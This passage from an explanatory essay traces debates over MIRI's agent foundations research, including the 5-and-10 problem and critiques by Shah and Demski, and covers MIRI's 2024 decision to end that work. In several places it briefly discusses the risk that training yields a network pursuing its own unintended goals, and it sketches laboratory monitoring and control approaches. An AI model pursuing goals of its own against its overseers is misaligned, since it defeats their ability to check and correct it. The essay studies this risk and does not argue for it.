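In the discussion below the essay, Ngo explained why a theory at the wrong level would be of little use for safety. An abstract theory of evolution might establish that species evolve faster when predators are around. The equivalent for AI might be that agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar environments, which is true but doesn't help anyone make an AI safe. A commenter objected that theory had already helped a little with deep learning. Deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, adapts an older algorithm with mathematical guarantees.

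Demski thought Ngo had misidentified the disagreement. He wrote that giving up realism about rationality would not much change his view of MIRI's research. Shah then listed what he thought MIRI believed. Demski agreed that people could learn more about ideal agents, and partly agreed that this would help them build AI they understood better, but he did not agree that it would happen in time to affect real systems. His view was closer to another that Shah had described, that current ways of building AI are so unpromising that even an unlikely route is worth trying. So Demski and Shah largely agreed about the timing, and differed more over whether ordinary machine learning research could make AI safe. They also found that they had meant different things by "realism about rationality". Shah had assumed an anti-realist would consider a theory of rationality about as real as the theory of liberalism,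 while Demski had compared it to population genetics.

### Designing agents and describing them

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, distinguishes theories for designing agents from theories for describing agents that already exist. The 5-and-10 problem is about design, because it shows that a natural way of writing a decision procedure fails. A theory of design can be simple even when existing agents are complicated. One commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that a full account of how birds work would be enormously complicated, yet engineers build aircraft that outfly birds without one.

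With a learned system, however, nobody writes the decision procedure. Engineers choose a network, data and a training method, and gradient descent produces the procedure. A theory of how to write a good decision procedure helps them only if they change how they build AI, or if they can use it to work out what to look for in the networks they train.

Decision theory may not help researchers work out what to look for inside a learned system. Lucius Bushnaq argues that expected-utility theory indicates which systems one can usefully model as making decisions. The less coherently a system behaves, the longer the utility function needed to describe it, until the description is no longer useful. But the theorems don't require an agent to represent its preferences anywhere in the algorithm it runs. A researcher who found no utility function inside a network would therefore not have refuted decision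 theory, and would need other mathematics to study what is inside.

### Shah's newsletter

Shah has probably written more carefully about embedded agency than any other critic, and his verdict is milder than "irrelevant". In *Alignment Newsletter 31*, he retold the puzzle without objecting to it and described the agent that takes the $5 as reasonable-looking. He had doubts about the search for *correct* counterfactuals. He noted that people can easily imagine taking the $10 but can't imagine 2 + 2 being 3, and that they disagree about what would happen if a country legalised drugs, partly because they disagree about what else to hold fixed. He suspected that people build causal models of some parts of the world, especially their own actions, and that disputes about counterfactuals are really disputes about those models. He admitted that this leaves open how people build the models.

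He was more troubled by another problem in embedded agency, which is that an agent smaller than its world may have no hypothesis that matches the truth. He couldn't see how to handle this even approximately, whereas for decision theory he could at least name approximate solutions that didn't obviously fail as systems grew.

In the next issue he endorsed curiosity-driven research and said he "wouldn't be surprised if intelligence was relatively environment-specific", which would mean there is no clean theory to find. Even so, he didn't want everyone at MIRI to move to applied alignment work. He also strongly agreed with Demski and Garrabrant that training can produce a network that pursues its own goals, which he thought could be catastrophic if nobody checked it.

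In the same issue, Shah responded to the blogger nostalgebraist, who had argued that many ideal theories of intelligence involve searching over all possible strategies and so tell you little about which practical strategy to use. One could call a chess expert an approximation to the rule "consult every possible chess player and weight them by past results", but nobody would learn to play chess from that rule. Shah partly agreed, but he thought Bayes' rule was an exception because it helps people weigh evidence even when they can consider only a few hypotheses. He also rejected the stronger conclusion that taking embeddedness seriously would make all such theories irrelevant or useless.

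Shah's later commentary on agent foundations was often warm. In issue 82 of the Alignment Newsletter, he defended the intuition behind functional decision theory. Bensinger, in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, uses that name to cover approaches in the style of updateless decision theory. Issue 127 is about Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's mathematical account of where an agent ends and its environment begins. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, another for the environment, and a function from each pair of options to a possible world. Shah liked the account and thought it made real progress on what it means for an agent to observe something. He also warned readers not to expect a result that "tells us how to look at a neural net and find agents within it". Cartesian frames don't settle the 5-and-10 problem either, because they assume the agent can freely choose among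 its options.

In issue 143 he called infra-Bayesianism "pretty cool". This theory lets an agent leave parts of the world, including itself, out of its predictions and prepare for the worst case in those parts. He added that he did not yet feel he understood embedded agency any better philosophically.

In this commentary, Shah doubts that a solution to the 5-and-10 problem will arrive in time or take the form of one correct theory of counterfactuals. He also doubts that such work will explain the first powerful AI systems, but he does not call the problem irrelevant.

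### What laboratories use in 2025 and 2026

Current practice partly tests that last prediction. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety, with Shah as lead author, proposes to deal with misaligned models by using AI to help people judge an AI's work, training models to behave well in unusual situations, and monitoring them in use. It also includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. None of these methods comes from the theory of ideal reasoners. Interpretability researchers, for example, study trained networks directly, without needing logical induction or an account of counterfactuals. Shah's older hope that early AI systems would help with later research has also survived in some form. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, he compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people, because more capable workers get more done, but someone has to be able to evaluate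 their work.

Google DeepMind's plan fits Shah's prediction, but it is evidence from only one laboratory, and Shah helped write it. The plan also doesn't show which of his two reasons for the prediction was right. Agent foundations may be of little use for understanding learned systems, or the work may not have been finished, especially since MIRI later moved away from it. The plan doesn't refute Bensinger either. He warned that developers without a theory of reasoning would struggle to predict what their systems would do or to find the causes of faults, and developers who have to monitor their models in use may be in that position. It is unclear whether solving the 5-and-10 problem would have helped them.

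The embedded agency material anticipated one problem that laboratories now work on, that training could produce a model with unintended goals. But the laboratories' methods for dealing with it come from machine learning, and people can understand the danger without any theorem about ideal agents.

Some theorists are trying to bring the two fields closer together. The research programme of Vanessa Kosoy, one of the creators of infra-Bayesianism, starts from agents that learn, so its results have a better chance of applying to trained networks than theorems about agents that search for proofs. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to calls for people to join her research, the latest from January 2026.

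## Why did MIRI stop its agent foundations research?

In 2024, MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations because they no longer expected it to produce important results before someone built dangerous AI. They did not say its puzzles had turned out to be irrelevant to neural networks. MIRI had made this kind of mathematics its main work in 2013 and first moved most of its effort elsewhere in 2017.

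### From mathematics to public warnings

In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research (MIRI, 2013). It chose mathematics partly because a mathematician can start work on a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. Its example of such a problem was the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an AI trying to prove that a rewritten version of itself will reason reliably. When MIRI posted a draft of one of its mathematical results, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

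In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to a second programme, which Soares described in *2018 Update* (2018) without giving technical details. Staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. They also looked for a replacement for gradient descent that was as widely applicable but easier to understand and align. The programme appealed partly because good engineers could speed it up, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, and Soares thought the work was urgent.

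The older research continued alongside the new work. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* reported both Soares's update and *Embedded Agency*, and Soares called embedded agency "a major focus". He saw the two programmes as different ways of pursuing "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

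MIRI's 2017 engineering programme failed before its agent foundations research stopped. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. A MIRI employee had to explain to one reader that the organisation was scaling back only this programme, not agent foundations.

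MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of 2020. One of Garrabrant's aims was to better explain what it means for one event to come before another. That question causes trouble when an agent can base its decisions on proofs about its own actions, as the 5-and-10 agent does. Demski's highlights from the same year included a revised argument that agents following causal decision theory can be led into losing bets.

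Over the next two years MIRI supported agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan. They began shifting to policy and communications in 2023. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, announced that this work would probably take priority over research. The agent foundations team left at the end of June.

By 2026 MIRI had more than reversed its 2013 decision about outreach. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, where its staff publish AI news and commentary every day. MIRI was also calling for a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, and its technical governance team was studying how governments could enforce one.

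### The reasons MIRI gave

Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, summarised the change of strategy in April 2024. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

According to Bourgon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. He also said that Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for a moratorium on large training runs had been the magazine's most viewed page for a week, and that policymakers had reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan.

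According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky originally set up and sponsored the agent foundations team, but as AI advanced they became increasingly pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity handles a smaller group's money. They decided instead to part ways with the team, though they praised its work. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that the decision process had taken up much of his research time that year.

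Lack of money doesn't explain why MIRI stopped this research. MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had enough in reserve to last just over two years, more than it usually had when it asked for donations. It was also hiring for its new teams.

A reader of *MIRI updates*, the newsletter's LessWrong version, asked why MIRI wouldn't keep sponsoring the research if it wanted a pause, since it presumably wanted someone to use the extra time. Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it. He said that he personally considered the field's existence a net benefit, and that MIRI was open to projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened.

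A lack of time can't be the only reason MIRI stopped, because a long enough pause would provide the time, and MIRI went on supporting other alignment work. Its leaders must also have thought agent foundations was less promising than the alternatives, or a worse fit for MIRI, but Bensinger didn't say why.

According to Bourgon's update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways of enhancing human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. This may help explain MIRI's decision, because someone who holds that view has less reason to pay today's researchers to work on alignment, even during a pause.

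Other staff had different levels of hope. One disagreed with the new strategy in a note to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength beyond the short term. They wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards.

During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, after the agent foundations team had gone, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee stressed that this was a personal opinion, not MIRI's position. The praise concerns the team's influence on other thinkers, so it is compatible with the leaders' view that the work would not produce enough in time.

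### Does the decision prove the critics right?

MIRI's decision to stop this research doesn't by itself show that the people who called it irrelevant were right. An organization might stop because the research's puzzles don't apply to learned systems, because the work is going too slowly, or because no technical research could be ready in time. MIRI's statements support these explanations to very different degrees.

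MIRI's reasons for stopping most directly support the criticism that the research was too slow. Shah had doubted that the theory would be ready for the first powerful AI systems, and Soares and Yudkowsky came to a similar conclusion. Critics can fairly claim that MIRI's leaders moved towards their view on this point, though timing was never the main dispute between Shah and Demski.

MIRI's *Research* page, as of November 2026, describes alignment research both at MIRI and elsewhere as extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. That includes prosaic alignment. In 2020, MIRI had already said that losing hope in its own recent projects hadn't made it any less pessimistic about the alternatives. Anyone who cites MIRI's retreat as expert testimony against agent foundations therefore has to explain why they ignore MIRI's view that machine learning methods won't be ready in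 time either.

MIRI never says in these announcements that it stopped because the puzzles don't apply to trained networks. Like Bensinger, Soares had defended the research in 2018 as a way to help developers understand the problem, and that defence doesn't require their networks to search for proofs. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own understanding of Yudkowsky's views during the 2025 fundraiser, said that the type of AI had never been crucial to the case for danger. He thought deep learning had, if anything, made matters worse, because developers now grow systems they don't understand. His argument may justify worrying about neural networks, but it doesn't show that the 5-and-10 problem helps anyone understand them.

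The history of the 2017 programme gives the critics some better evidence. Soares thought that an AI built on principles like those of 2018's systems would be too opaque to align in practice, so MIRI tried to invent an alternative to gradient descent. A theory of good reasoning would be easiest to apply to an AI whose designers understood its parts. When MIRI failed to find a way to build one, and AI companies kept training neural networks, the theory lost what was probably its most direct route into real systems. This is an inference from the order of events. MIRI did not give this reason, and kept the agent foundations team for another three and a half years.

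Some of the slowness may also have come from MIRI's secrecy. From 2018 it kept new results private by default, and in 2020 it said that this policy covered most of its research outside the 2017 programme too. Demski came to believe that secrecy slowed research significantly, because researchers who can't publish get less feedback, though he knew that some people at MIRI disagreed. The team did publish *Embedded Agency* and Cartesian frames, which anyone could build on or criticise, so secrecy can explain only part of the slowness.

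### The team after MIRI

Garrabrant and his colleagues left to continue as independent researchers. One commenter on *MIRI updates* drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that they would be better off in an organisation devoted to agent foundations, where they could raise their own money and set their own agendas, than in one with little hope for their work. He was helping them look for fiscal sponsorship. Because the team had not chosen a leader or a shared agenda, he expected the first step to be an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

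Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. He opened a Patreon account to collect regular payments from supporters, but didn't expect it to become his main source of income. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then available to earn a full salary. Others urged him to add more expensive levels, and someone promptly signed up at $500.

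Demski expected to continue working on agent foundations, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main programme, on "tiling" agents, studies when an agent that can modify itself will keep properties such as those that make it safe. *Understanding Trust* later took up the same question. The hard part is trusting a successor at least as intelligent as the agent itself, rather than copying the properties. Because the agent can't predict the successor's actions in detail, it needs general grounds for trust. Demski hopes that the answers will also help people decide when they can justifiably trust an AI.

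Löb's theorem connects this research with the 5-and-10 problem, but this research concerns whether an agent should trust its successor, while the 5-and-10 problem concerns what would follow from an action the agent won't take. Demski did not list counterfactuals among his plans when he left MIRI, although he also meant to continue the broader work of deconfusion, giving human values as an example.

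Others have continued to work in the field. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists 2025 work by Kosoy on a problem in learning theory and by Cole Wyeth on learners whose workings can be inspected. In November 2025, Alex Altair wrote about which types of systems the field might usefully study.

It is less clear who funds agent foundations research now. MIRI is no longer the obvious funder. In its fundraiser at the end of 2025, it sought at least $6 million, mainly for communications and governance, and said that it still supported a small amount of alignment research by its own staff (MIRI, 2025).
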